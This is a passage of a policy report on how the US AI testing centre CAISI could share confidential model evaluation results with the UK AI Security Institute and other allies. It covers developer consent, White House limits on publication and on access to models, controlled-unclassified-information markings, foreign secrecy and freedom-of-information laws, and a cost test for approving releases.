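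CAISI does not appear to use the same contracts with the leading model developers. NIST's March 2026 briefing lists its agreements with frontier laboratories as memorandums of understanding, and those with METR (a non-profit that tests AI models), the research institute RAND, Scale AI and others as CRADAs or data transfer agreements. CAISI therefore should not assume that the five-year protection covers results from a developer's model. It would have to read that developer's memorandum to check whether the parties adopted the same terms or made a separate research agreement.

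### Consent given once

The public descriptions of the developer agreements don't settle whether they permit disclosure to foreign governments. NIST's 2024 announcement of the first two, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, stated that the American institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback "in close collaboration" with its British partner. That would be hard to do without showing the British something about the results. But the announcement doesn't establish that the agreements had a clause permitting disclosure, and CAISI has since renegotiated them.

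The announcement of the May 2026 agreements mentions information-sharing, product improvements and a clear understanding within government of what models can do, but not sending results abroad. The March briefing is more encouraging because it lists the "confidential sharing of evaluation results" among the benefits of CAISI's memorandums and includes UK AISI as a partner in the same row as the developers. However, the row does not show which benefit belongs to which partner, so it is evidence that the British memorandum was still in use in March, but not that developers had agreed to foreign sharing.

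Results have also been shared in the other direction. In 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and gave its results to the American institute under their memorandum. MeriTalk quotes Anthropic's description of the exchange, so the company knew about it and was content to announce it. This example shows that a developer can accept sharing between the two institutes, but not what Anthropic had agreed to in writing or whether another developer would accept the same.

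A developer could give consent in the agreement instead of for each report, if the consent were specific enough for a CAISI employee to apply without guessing. It should name UK AISI rather than "allied governments", and describe the information and the purpose. For the invented report, the developer might let CAISI send the model's version, settings, scores and threshold judgements to UK AISI's testers for safety evaluation, before or after release. The consent might exclude training methods, launch dates and anything that would help someone copy the model.

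Those terms would cover most of portion A and the part of portion D that readers need to understand portion A. For transcripts, the developer could ask for a short notice period, perhaps three working days, after which CAISI could send them unless the developer objected. This would be slower than full advance consent, but even UK AISI's lightest tests last longer than three days. The notice period would also give the developer a chance to find its own secrets in thousands of lines of transcript.

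The agreement also needs to cover changes in circumstances. A developer may accept UK AISI as a recipient but object if the British government gives the institute regulatory powers, or if British secrecy law cannot protect a particular document. The developer should be able to withdraw consent for future results without making earlier transfers unlawful. CAISI should record which version of the agreement covered each test, since models that arrived under older terms may still be in use after a renegotiation.

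Results from the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 may need their own clause. The order allows developers to give the government access subject to confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements. If a developer supplied its model to the NSA on those terms, permission in its CAISI agreement might not cover the NSA's findings. A joint test should therefore begin with one written list of permitted recipients that applies to every participating agency.

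If CAISI does not have consent to share a result, it can ask the developer to contact the UK's AI Security Institute directly. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI work with both it and CAISI, so those companies already have this route. The developer could send the confidential parts of portion D under its own British agreement, and CAISI could send only its score. The company would then be the exporter and would have to check the export rules itself, because the exception for exports by American agencies would not cover it.

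## How the White House has limited model access and publication

The White House can stop CAISI from releasing a result even when CAISI has every approval the law requires, and it can press developers not to let an ally test a model itself. In 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing and asked developers to let American testers see new models before British ones. Dissemination labels don't record such decisions, so a page marked "REL TO USA, GBR" would look the same to a CAISI evaluator whether or not the White House had asked CAISI to withhold it.

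Much of what the public knows about these steps comes from people who would not give their names.

| When (2026) | Restriction | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | CAISI stops issuing public reports | A White House statement that did not address the halt | The instruction and who gave it |
| August to October | The White House keeps its testing framework secret | The government's letter refusing to release it | Nothing essential |
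| September | New models go to American testers before UK AISI | A British statement about close cooperation | The request, the office that made it and the reason |
| September | UK AISI does not receive Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's announcement and a letter from UK AISI's director | Any link to the White House request |
| November | CAISI staff report informally to a White House office | A White House statement that did not answer specific questions | The change in reporting |

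### The halt to public reports

The Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Six days later the announcement was no longer on its website, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

In June, Hindustan Times republished a *Wall Street Journal* report, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that offered an explanation. Its unnamed sources said the White House had ordered the removal while finishing Executive Order 14409, which gives the NSA the final decision on which models count as covered frontier models. They also said officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had since told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government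 put the order into effect. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

The evidence for the instruction comes from anonymous accounts, but there is better evidence that the reports stopped. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and the Associated Press found in November that CAISI was still not publishing. By then, the pause, which was tied to carrying out one order, had lasted five months.

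The *Journal*'s sources described a dispute over who should test models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, and OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's powers. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow new releases. CAISI seemed to be losing the dispute, since a national security memorandum the White House published that month named security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

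CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, and the publication halt as described does not forbid it from sending a report privately to London. The halt mainly hurts allies with weaker ties to Washington. Kenya's government could read a public report without asking anyone, but now CAISI would have to judge the government's purpose, and a disclosure official might have to approve the transfer.

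The CUI rule offers no remedy when a report is withheld. Holders can challenge a label, but a report can be withheld without one, and neither the public nor an ally has a right to receive it.

### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

The executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine models before release. The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the text.

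Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. TechRadar reported that the group also wanted a court order to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

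The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, sent the refusal by letter on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government offered as its record of the framework's legal authority.

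The other 28 records are the most relevant to allies. They are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government argued that it had drawn the names from confidential customer lists, so they were commercial as well as national security information. If a developer refused UK AISI's request for a model, British officials could not consult a published rule to learn whether the framework excluded all foreign testers or the government had left their institute off a list.

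Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying benchmarks stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role. Secrecy is harder to defend for the framework than for the benchmarks, because a description of how companies take part need not reveal any test tasks. The government could have released one with the sensitive lines blacked out, but the government claimed in its letter that no part could be separated in this way. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim as of 6 November.

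### American tests before British ones

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was therefore better attested than the June instruction to CAISI, though no named source had confirmed it.

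*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. The other reports describe a request about new models in general.

The senior official explained to Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The argument has some force when a model is good at finding software flaws, because anyone with access could find weaknesses in American networks before their owners had repaired them. It is a weaker reason to withhold models from UK AISI, given its record of handling unreleased models. British hospitals and banks also run much of the same software, so a delay that protects American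 systems can leave British ones exposed.

A British government spokesperson made that point more diplomatically, saying that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. The spokesperson added that UK AISI still worked closely with the American government and both companies, but neither confirmed nor denied the request.

Mythos 5.1 is the clearest known case of a model that UK AISI did not get. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to international partners. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has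 publicly blamed the White House. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to be following the request, and the company declined to comment.

None of these reports describes a legal order behind the request, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously. In June, a licensing letter from Commerce had led it to turn off two families of models for all its customers.

The request also makes it harder to avoid the approval rules by having the developer deal with UK AISI directly. For the invented report, CAISI could send its score and leave the developer to supply the confidential details in portion D. But a company that has agreed to withhold its model from UK AISI will probably not send the institute its design details. The company's written consent in a CAISI agreement might not help much either if another part of the government is asking it to wait.

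### Who directs CAISI

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but in November two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and instead described Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report he had commissioned on AI risks.

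CAISI was poorly placed to resist. In April the White House had asked for the resignation of its new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had arrived days earlier. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, feared that treating model safety as a matter for executive secrecy would push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought that a closer connection to the President could win more influence and money for CAISI, which has only $10 million a year. But more influence and money would not help an ally find out whether the White House had changed a finding.

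UK AISI would find portion A particularly hard to check, because a threshold judgement is short and easy to soften. A British official who read "the model shows moderate cyber ability" could not tell whether CAISI's evaluators had originally written "high". The test tasks and transcripts would help her check. An informal reporting line also makes it unclear who can promise a result. If NIST appointed a disclosure official to approve transfers, the White House could override that official's decision by telephone without leaving a record in the file. Commerce could reduce both problems by recording who approved each transfer and whether anyone outside CAISI had changed the findings.

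The administration next turned to the companies' own controls. On 3 December, its AI task force met the companies that had signed September's voluntary accord on AI safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. The companies will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines applies to CAISI's reports or British access to models.

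### Testing that continued

UK AISI kept access to at least one American model. De Zoete's letter said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The senior official's claim that American review came first for every frontier model is consistent with the letter only if American testers had already examined Astra. By running its own test, UK AISI could obtain scores and transcripts without waiting for an American disclosure official to release CAISI's.

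In July, a month after the reported halt to public reports, CAISI and UK AISI also jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. A joint test of such a model avoids several of the obstacles that the invented report would meet. Both institutes can run it without asking its developer, and the White House cannot keep it from British testers by asking an American company to wait. Because the model is already public, there are no launch plans to leak, and the institutes share nothing like portion D. Neither institute risks losing early access to an American developer's next model if a score leaks.

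The other portions can still cause harm. Test tasks can leak into training data, and accurate nuclear answers can be Restricted Data. A transcript like portion C may even be more dangerous, because someone who steals it can download the same model and ask it to repeat the attack.

### Access to a model and access to results

An ally that can test a model itself depends less on American results. UK AISI could produce its own version of portion A and would get the settings in portion D from the developer, so a week's delay in Washington would matter much less. It would still want CAISI's version, because two independent scores are more informative than one and because CAISI's partners in the security agencies may know of threats that British testers do not.

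UK AISI has no score of its own for a model like Mythos 5.1, and CAISI no longer publishes one. A short private warning about what the model can do (portion A) would therefore be more useful to Britain than any other portion. It is also the easiest portion to send under the CUI rule, since it probably fits no CUI category. The test tasks would be less useful than usual because British testers could try them only on other models.

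Withholding the model also weakens the legal case for sharing the tasks, because that case rests mainly on the value of having UK AISI rerun them, which it cannot do without the model. UK AISI also has less to offer in return, which counts against releasing any result that is classified military information.

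## What the receiving government must do with a marked result

A label such as "CUI//ISVI//REL TO USA, GBR" binds the American official who sends the page but not the British official who receives it, because the CUI rule in the Code of Federal Regulations applies to outsiders only through agreements. If a UK AISI tester forwarded portion B, which contains the test tasks and prompting methods, to a friend at a British AI company, the US government could not use the rule to punish the tester.

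An agreement could bind her employer, and British law could bind her personally. UK AISI also has a practical reason to be careful, because CAISI can stop sending results. That threat deters leaks only if UK AISI expects CAISI to find out about them and believes that careful handling will keep the results coming. Washington has given UK AISI some reason to doubt the latter. The US suspended a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025 and reportedly asked developers in 2026 to hold new models back from UK AISI. The reported reasons did not include careless handling of American information in either case.

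### What the CUI rule lets CAISI ask for

Agencies should make an agreement with a foreign recipient of CUI when feasible, and a memorandum is enough. Under section 2002.16(a)(5)(iii), they should "encourage" the recipient to follow the CUI programme as far as possible, and may judge how much of it to explain. But agreements with an American company or a state police force must require compliance with the programme, warn of penalties for misuse and oblige the recipient to report any failure to comply. Crowell & Moring's *National Archives Issues Non-FAR-Based Guidance for Controlled Unclassified Information* describes model wording that the Information Security Oversight Office issued in 2018 for domestic agreements. CAISI could use that wording, but would have to adapt it for a foreign government.

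The ban on parallel marking schemes applies in both directions, so CAISI must use CUI markings on any CUI it sends to or receives from UK AISI. A table of equivalent British handling rules is probably allowed, because it creates no new label. Documents sent to the UK would keep their CUI banner, and British staff would use the table to look up which rules to apply.

Section 2002.22(b) bars agencies from using agreements to add handling restrictions that the CUI programme does not permit, so CAISI needs a basis in the programme for each clause. A REL TO or DL ONLY label can justify a ban on passing portion B to other countries, and the lawful government purpose test can justify a limit on its use. A demand that UK AISI delete every file after thirty days would be harder to defend, because the rule sets no such time limit.

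The rule also limits the level of security that CAISI can require. Agencies must protect CUI Basic at no less than the "moderate" level of confidentiality, the middle of three federal levels. They may require more only internally or by agreement with other agencies and non-executive branch entities, neither of which includes foreign governments. Read literally, the rule lets CAISI demand high-level protection for portion C, the transcripts with the unpatched flaw, from a US contractor but not from a British ministry. UK AISI could still choose to provide it. CAISI could also keep the transcripts on its own server and let British testers read them there, so federal security rules would still apply.

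For computers outside the federal government, the rule relies on a NIST catalogue of security requirements, Special Publication 800-171. Foreign governments already know it. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Industry Handling of UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE Information* (2021) lists it among several standards that Australian defence companies may meet to hold sensitive British information. CAISI could likewise accept a British standard that gives roughly equal protection.

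### Clauses for a working agreement

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, by Pistillo and Stix (2024), proposed that AI safety institutes mark sensitive findings as controlled, or classify them, and exchange them under the frameworks that governments already use for classified information. An agreement limited to classified information would not cover controlled unclassified information (CUI), so CAISI would need a broader agreement.

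The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2026), a treaty with Hungary, defines the information it covers as any that either government decides to protect, down to the British marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. It does not oblige either side to share anything. The table adapts the treaty's terms to portion B and models breach reports on the CUI rule's terms for domestic recipients.

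| Clause | Existing model | Version for portion B |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent markings | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE matches Hungary's lowest level | The CUI banner stays; British staff handle the page as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
| Permitted uses | Only the purpose of the transfer, unless the supplier agrees in writing to another | Rerunning the tasks and checking CAISI's score, but not training models |
| Originator control | No disclosure to third parties or the public without the supplier's written approval | Only recipients named on the label or its list |
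| Staff access | People who need the information and have had a security briefing; no clearance at the lowest level | UK AISI's cyber evaluation team |
| Storage | The protection that the recipient gives its own information at that level | Encrypted transfer and a folder that only the team can open |
| Breach reports | Domestic recipients report failures to comply to the agency that sent the CUI | A prompt report to a named CAISI official |
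| Information requests | Immediate written notice, then consultation before a decision | The same, with time for CAISI to consult the developer |
| Return or destruction | Destruction under the recipient's own standards when it no longer needs the information | Deletion when UK AISI retires the tasks, including copies inside testing software |

Originator control in the Hungarian treaty does not stop the receiving government from sharing information internally. A ministry may pass it to another public body that needs it for its work, provided the original purpose still applies. Under the same wording, UK AISI could give portion C to a British intelligence agency that was helping with the evaluation. If CAISI wants to prevent that, it should name UK AISI, not the British government, as the recipient and attach a DL ONLY list to support the restriction.

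A binding version would take time. The Hungarian treaty entered into force almost a year after the two governments signed it, and American law requires an agency to consult the Secretary of State before concluding a binding international agreement. The two institutes could write the same terms into a memorandum much sooner.

### What Washington and London have already signed

The memorandum of April 2024 does not appear to contain these clauses. The UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), says the institutes "intend to" share information across all their activities, subject to national laws and contracts. Governments normally use "intend to" when they don't want to create legal obligations. The reference to contracts leaves each developer's agreement with CAISI in force. The summary does not cover confidentiality, storage or onward sharing. The US Department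 of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promises that the countries will share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of models, but sets no conditions.

The next agreement was the Technology Prosperity Deal of 18 September 2025. Its text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, expressly creates no legally binding obligations. It commits the two governments to "advancing the partnership" between CAISI and UK AISI by working on measurement, improving understanding of the most advanced models and exchanging staff. It has no confidentiality clause and leaves existing agreements, including the 2024 memorandum, unchanged.

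Either government can end the US-UK tech prosperity deal by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. Washington suspended the deal without using that procedure three months after the signing because it wanted British concessions on unrelated trade matters, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Talks had resumed by February, focusing first on nuclear and fusion energy, according to domain-b's *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume with focus on nuclear and fusion* (2026).

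CAISI therefore has no published promise from Britain to keep its results confidential. But British policy and law protect foreign information even without one.

### Portion B in London

The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), a guide for security officials, requires British bodies by default to protect another country's unclassified information under the rules for OFFICIAL, the lowest British classification. They may not publish it or give it to a third party without the originator's specific authorization. These requirements cover portion B, because CUI is unclassified in American law. They also cover portion A, the headline score, even if the United States sends it without a CUI label. British policy would thus restrict the score more than American policy does.

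However, the guide's duties to investigate and report a breach apply to a partner's classified information, so UK AISI might have no duty under the guide to tell anyone that it had lost a CUI file. In the Government Security Group's *Exchanging classified information internationally*, the UK National Security Authority, the British office responsible for foreign secrets, also describes its job as protecting classified information. CAISI therefore needs its own clause on breach reports. It should also ask for the current policy, since the guide dates from March 2020 and the UK government's *Guidance 1.7* refers officials to a separate document that they must obtain from the Government Security Group.

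The ordinary rules for OFFICIAL are too loose for portion B. Under the UK government's *Guidance 1.1*, staff can share OFFICIAL information with partner organizations without asking the person who created it. A tester who knew only that rule might send the tasks to a university without realizing that foreign information needs the originator's permission.

OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE would be safer. British officials use it for information that interests hostile actors and whose loss could cause moderate, short-term damage, including to relations with other countries. They must lock up paper copies and save files only in folders restricted to people who need the information. Before sharing it outside their organization, they should ask its creator where possible. If it also carries the instruction RECIPIENTS ONLY, they must get the creator's formal approval and copy the creator into any onward message.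 If UK AISI treated CAISI as the creator, CAISI would see where portion B went.

British staff do not replace the markings on foreign classified documents, and they would be wise not to replace the CUI banner either. They could mark the covering email and the folder "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE – RECIPIENTS ONLY". That British marking may be too low for some prompts. A method that defeated the safeguards of many models could do lasting damage, so British officials might decide to treat it as SECRET even though CAISI had not classified it.

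The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds a criminal penalty of up to two years in prison. Under section 3, current and former British officials and government contractors commit an offence if they disclose confidential information from another state without lawful authority and the disclosure is damaging. Information is confidential if Britain obtained it on terms that require confidence, or in circumstances that make it reasonable for the other state to expect it. A court may infer that a disclosure was damaging from the fact that the information was confidential.

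A CUI banner would therefore be useful evidence in a British court, although the CUI rule has no force there. A non-binding memorandum would also help because it could show what the United States reasonably expected. The clearest evidence would be a sentence in the covering letter stating that CAISI supplies portion B in confidence and for a named purpose. CAISI may have no power to control portion A, so for that portion it could state only that it has not published the score and rely on British policy for the restriction. Whatever the letter contains, only British authorities can decide to prosecute.

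The same test of confidence matters when a member of the public requests the result. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to its records. A journalist who failed to get portion A from CAISI could request UK AISI's copy. Section 27 of the Act exempts information whose release would probably harm relations with another state, and separately exempts confidential information obtained from one. Neither exemption is absolute, so the department must weigh the public interest in secrecy against that in disclosure. The requester can appeal to an independent commissioner and then to a tribunal.

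CAISI would have a strong case for keeping portion B secret, because publication would ruin the test and could help attackers. Its case for withholding portion A would be weaker if the model were already on sale and the score bore on public safety. Section 41 of the Act covers information that someone could sue to keep confidential, and might suit the developer's secrets in portion D. The Act itself sets no such balancing test for this section. An agreement can require UK AISI to warn CAISI of a request and consult it, but cannot let CAISI block a release that British law requires the department to make.

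### A regulator in Brussels

The European Union's seat in the Network raises a different problem because the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that deals with advanced models, is a regulator. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain in doing so confidential. The interests it protects include trade secrets, public and national security, and classified information. The authorities must also keep the information secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

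Those duties would cover portion B if the AI Office received it while supervising a model under the Act. They apply less clearly if the office received it while researching test methods as a member of the Network. CAISI should ask the Commission to confirm in writing that Article 78 applies in both cases.

The AI Office could keep a result confidential and still act on it. It can demand documents from a model's developer, test the model and require changes, and the Commission can impose fines. If CAISI sent the office portion A as a scientific courtesy, the score could prompt an investigation of an American company. CAISI could ask the office to use results only for research, but a regulator may be unable to promise that it will ignore evidence of a serious risk. If American officials could not accept regulatory use, they would have to withhold the score.

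Article 78 gives CAISI little control over onward sharing. It requires consulting the EU national authority that supplied certain confidential information about high-risk systems before disclosing it, but it doesn't require consulting a foreign government. It also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if a confidentiality arrangement between them guarantees adequate protection. CAISI is not a regulator, so the Commission might doubt that it could use this provision to send results back to Washington. Any agreement should state whether the AI Office may pass American results to authorities in the 27 member states.

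EU law protects foreign information from public requests somewhat better than British law does. Regulation 1049/2001, on access to EU documents, requires the Commission to refuse a request if disclosure would undermine international relations, regardless of the public interest in release. The Commission normally consults a document's outside author before releasing it, but the Commission makes the final decision.

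Section 13 of Canada's Access to Information Act requires government bodies to withhold information they obtained in confidence from a foreign government, unless that government consents to its release or has already published it. For results sent in confidence, CAISI would in effect have a veto it lacks in London and Brussels. Canada marks sensitive information outside the national interest as Protected A, B or C, according to how much harm a leak would do. An agreement with Canada would have to specify which of the three applies to CUI, because the American system has no comparable scale.

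### Passing a result to the rest of the Network

Suppose UK AISI, which coordinates the Network, wants to send portion B to the eight members besides itself and CAISI. British policy requires it to ask CAISI first, and each new recipient would need the same American checks as if CAISI were sending the tasks directly. UK AISI cannot apply the lawful government purpose test on CAISI's behalf. If portion B contained export-controlled technology, American export rules would apply to a transfer from London to Nairobi just as they would to one from Washington.

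UK AISI would also need a way to hold the other members to its promises. The UK government's 2020 list of general security treaties includes France and Japan, but none of the other six members. Australia has an arrangement with Britain for sensitive markings, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Australia arrangements for the handling and transmission of Defence Classified Information* concerns defence suppliers. If a copy leaked in a country with no agreement, CAISI would depend on UK AISI to discover the leak and report it.

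It would usually be simpler for CAISI to send portion B itself. Each recipient would then make its promises directly to CAISI and report any breach to it. When members run a joint test, CAISI could instead give UK AISI advance permission to share the tasks with the participating institutes. The permission should name those institutes, so that a member that joins later does not receive the tasks automatically.

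A joint report is harder to handle because it mixes the two institutes' material. The CUI rule counts restating or paraphrasing as re-use, so British authors could not remove the controls on an American prompt by rewording it. British policy allows a document that combines both countries' classified information to carry both countries' markings, and a joint report could do the same. Because the markings would not establish who may approve the report's release, the agreement should require each government's consent to release the passages that came from it.

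UK AISI should keep control of its own findings. A useful term in the Hungarian treaty leaves each government unbound with respect to information that is exclusively its own. If British testers ran their own tasks on the model and scored it at 68%, they would not need CAISI's permission to publish that figure, though their agreement with the developer might restrict them. If they got 68% by running portion B, the score would be a British finding from an American test. CAISI could reasonably object to a description of the prompts, but it would have a weaker claim over the score.

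The institutes should settle such cases before the test begins. They could agree that UK AISI may publish any score it produces, that neither side will describe the other's tasks without permission, and that American material will go in a separate annex. If CAISI later refused to release the annex, UK AISI could still publish the rest.

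## Whether marking can replace approval of each item

Even after the British government has promised to protect American evaluation results, someone in the US government must still decide to release each one. CAISI could require an official to approve every item, let evaluators send anything in a class that an official has already cleared, or let them send most items and refer a few defined kinds to the official. Classification, nuclear, export and trade-secret rules require separate approvals, so a label alone cannot authorize the release of every item. For the remaining items, the choice depends on how often each method leads to mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

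### Three ways to release a result

When an official approves every item, she reads the score, the test tasks and each transcript, and signs a release for each recipient. If each of the 1,800 rulings needed to send forty reports to the whole Network took three hours (an invented figure), they would take 5,400 hours a year, the work of about three full-time officials. Transcripts would add to this, since an official who spent 15 minutes on each of 5,000 transcripts would need more than seven months to read them.

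Under release by label, evaluators decide whether a page belongs to a class already cleared for release, then label and send it. The Air Force let its staff release much ordinary CUI in a similar way, and a REL TO marking can record such an advance approval. The approving official's workload hardly grows with the number of items, but only the evaluator reads a page before it is sent.

In a mixed system, the official also lists what evaluators may not send without approval, such as any transcript that contains a working attack. If the official still had to make a fifth of the 1,800 rulings, they would take 1,080 hours, or about 60% of one official's working year.

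| | Approval of every item | Release by label | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks, and longer when reports arrive together | Same day | Same day for most items, days for the rest |
| Staff | More officials for every new item and recipient | One official to write the classes, and trained evaluators | Part of one official's time, and trained evaluators |
| Wrongful release | Rare if the official understands the tests and has time to read | Depends on the evaluator, and a bad rule affects a whole class | Rare for the listed kinds, if evaluators recognize them |
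| Wrongful withholding | Common, through delay and caution | Rare if the classes are broad, common if staff default to NOFORN | Mostly limited to the listed kinds |
| Accountability | A signed decision for each item | Split between the author of the class and the evaluator | Signed decisions for risky items and a log for the rest |

An official who signs forty releases a day may not have read them, so a signature on every item can provide less accountability than it appears to. Release by label can leave responsibility in dispute. If portion C leaked, the official could blame the evaluator for misreading the class, and the evaluator could blame the wording of the class. CAISI would need a log of who sent each item, under which class and which version of that class. The log would also help to expose interference from outside CAISI, because someone would have to explain why an item that fitted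 a class was never sent.

### A simple cost test

Review is worth its cost when

(error rate by label − error rate by review) × loss from a wrongful release > extra cost of review and delay.

In an example with invented figures, evaluators who release by label wrongly send 2% of items, and a reviewing official wrongly sends 0.5%. Labelling an item imposes a burden of 1 unit, and reviewing it imposes 30 units, including the harm from delay. Review then prevents 1.5 wrongful releases in every 100 items and adds 29 units of burden per item. Dividing 29 by 0.015 gives about 1,933, so review is worthwhile when a wrongful release would do more than about 1,933 units of harm.

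CAISI should release a headline score based on its marking alone if leaking it would cause a loss of 500 units. It should review a working attack individually if a leak would cause a loss of 20,000 units, because review would prevent an average loss of 300 units per item and use only 29 more units than marking.

The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. If a hurried official wrongly sends 1.5% of items instead of 0.5%, it rises to 5,800 units. If careless evaluators have an error rate of 10%, it falls to about 305. If review delays a warning until after a model's launch, and the delay causes another 100 units of loss, it rises to 8,600. Such delays could hurt Britain more than before, because the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until Americans had tested them.

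The test leaves out the harm from wrongly withholding results. To include it, CAISI can take the share of items that review wrongly withholds, subtract the share that labelling wrongly withholds, multiply the difference by the loss from each item, and add the result to the right-hand side. If review wrongly withholds 10% of items and labelling 4%, and an ally loses 200 units from each, the extra loss from review rises from 29 to 41 units and the threshold becomes about 2,733.

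The same arithmetic shows how labelling some items and reviewing others can work better than doing either for all of them. Suppose a test produces 1,000 transcripts, of which fifty contain working attacks. Wrongly releasing one of those fifty would cause a loss of 20,000 units, compared with 100 units for each of the other 950. Including expected losses, the total is 22,900 units if everything is labelled, 35,475 if everything is reviewed, and 9,350 if evaluators label the 950 and an official reads the fifty.

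That saving depends on finding the fifty transcripts that need the official's review. Evaluators who labelled everything would, on average, wrongly release one of them. If the sorting misses that same transcript, the official reviews only the other 49 and the leak still happens. The rule for sending a transcript to review should therefore be cruder than the rule for releasing it. For example, it is easier to tell whether the model got into a machine than whether the transcript would help an attacker. The official would have to read some harmless transcripts, but at only 30 units each.

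### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats mistakes as separate events, but one wrong marking rule can cause the same mistake across hundreds of items. For example, Commerce might clear "transcripts of failed attacks" because it assumes that failure is harmless. But if a model fails at the last of ten steps, the transcript still contains the first nine. Evaluators would apply the label correctly and send every such transcript to London. Twenty of these transcripts might show several ways into the same product, while twenty unrelated mistakes might each reveal a little about a different one. Reviewers who follow the same guidance can repeat the error, but an official who keeps seeing nearly complete attacks has a chance to notice and correct the rule.

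Items that are harmless alone can also reveal more when combined. One transcript may name a product, another its version, and a third the command that crashed it. An evaluator could label each one correctly and still miss the connection, and an official approving them one at a time could miss it just as easily. Marking and item-by-item approval therefore both need a record of what each recipient already holds and someone who periodically reads the collection as a whole.

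Waiting also has some value, because release cannot be undone and CAISI may learn something useful in the meantime, such as that a manufacturer will publish a repair on Friday. The formula counts delay only as a loss and leaves out this value. The chance to learn more is a good reason to hold portion C for a few days, but a weaker reason to hold portion A, which is most useful before launch.

### What audits of marking have found

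No published audit appears to have measured either error rate in the formula. The closest evidence concerns whether staff mark documents properly.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) examined 300 of 5,527 documents from nine parts of the Defense Department. The auditors found that 46% lacked the CUI header and footer, and 48% lacked the first-page block naming the responsible office, the category and any dissemination label. Of 31 emails that contained CUI, 27 had no CUI header and footer. The auditors did not draw a statistical sample, so these percentages apply only to the documents they read.

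A missing header matters for release by label because a reader may take an unmarked page for an uncontrolled one. Someone who relies on the block to find a NOFORN label will not find it if the block is missing. However, a missing header does not mean a document was wrongly released, and the audit did not measure how many documents reached the wrong people.

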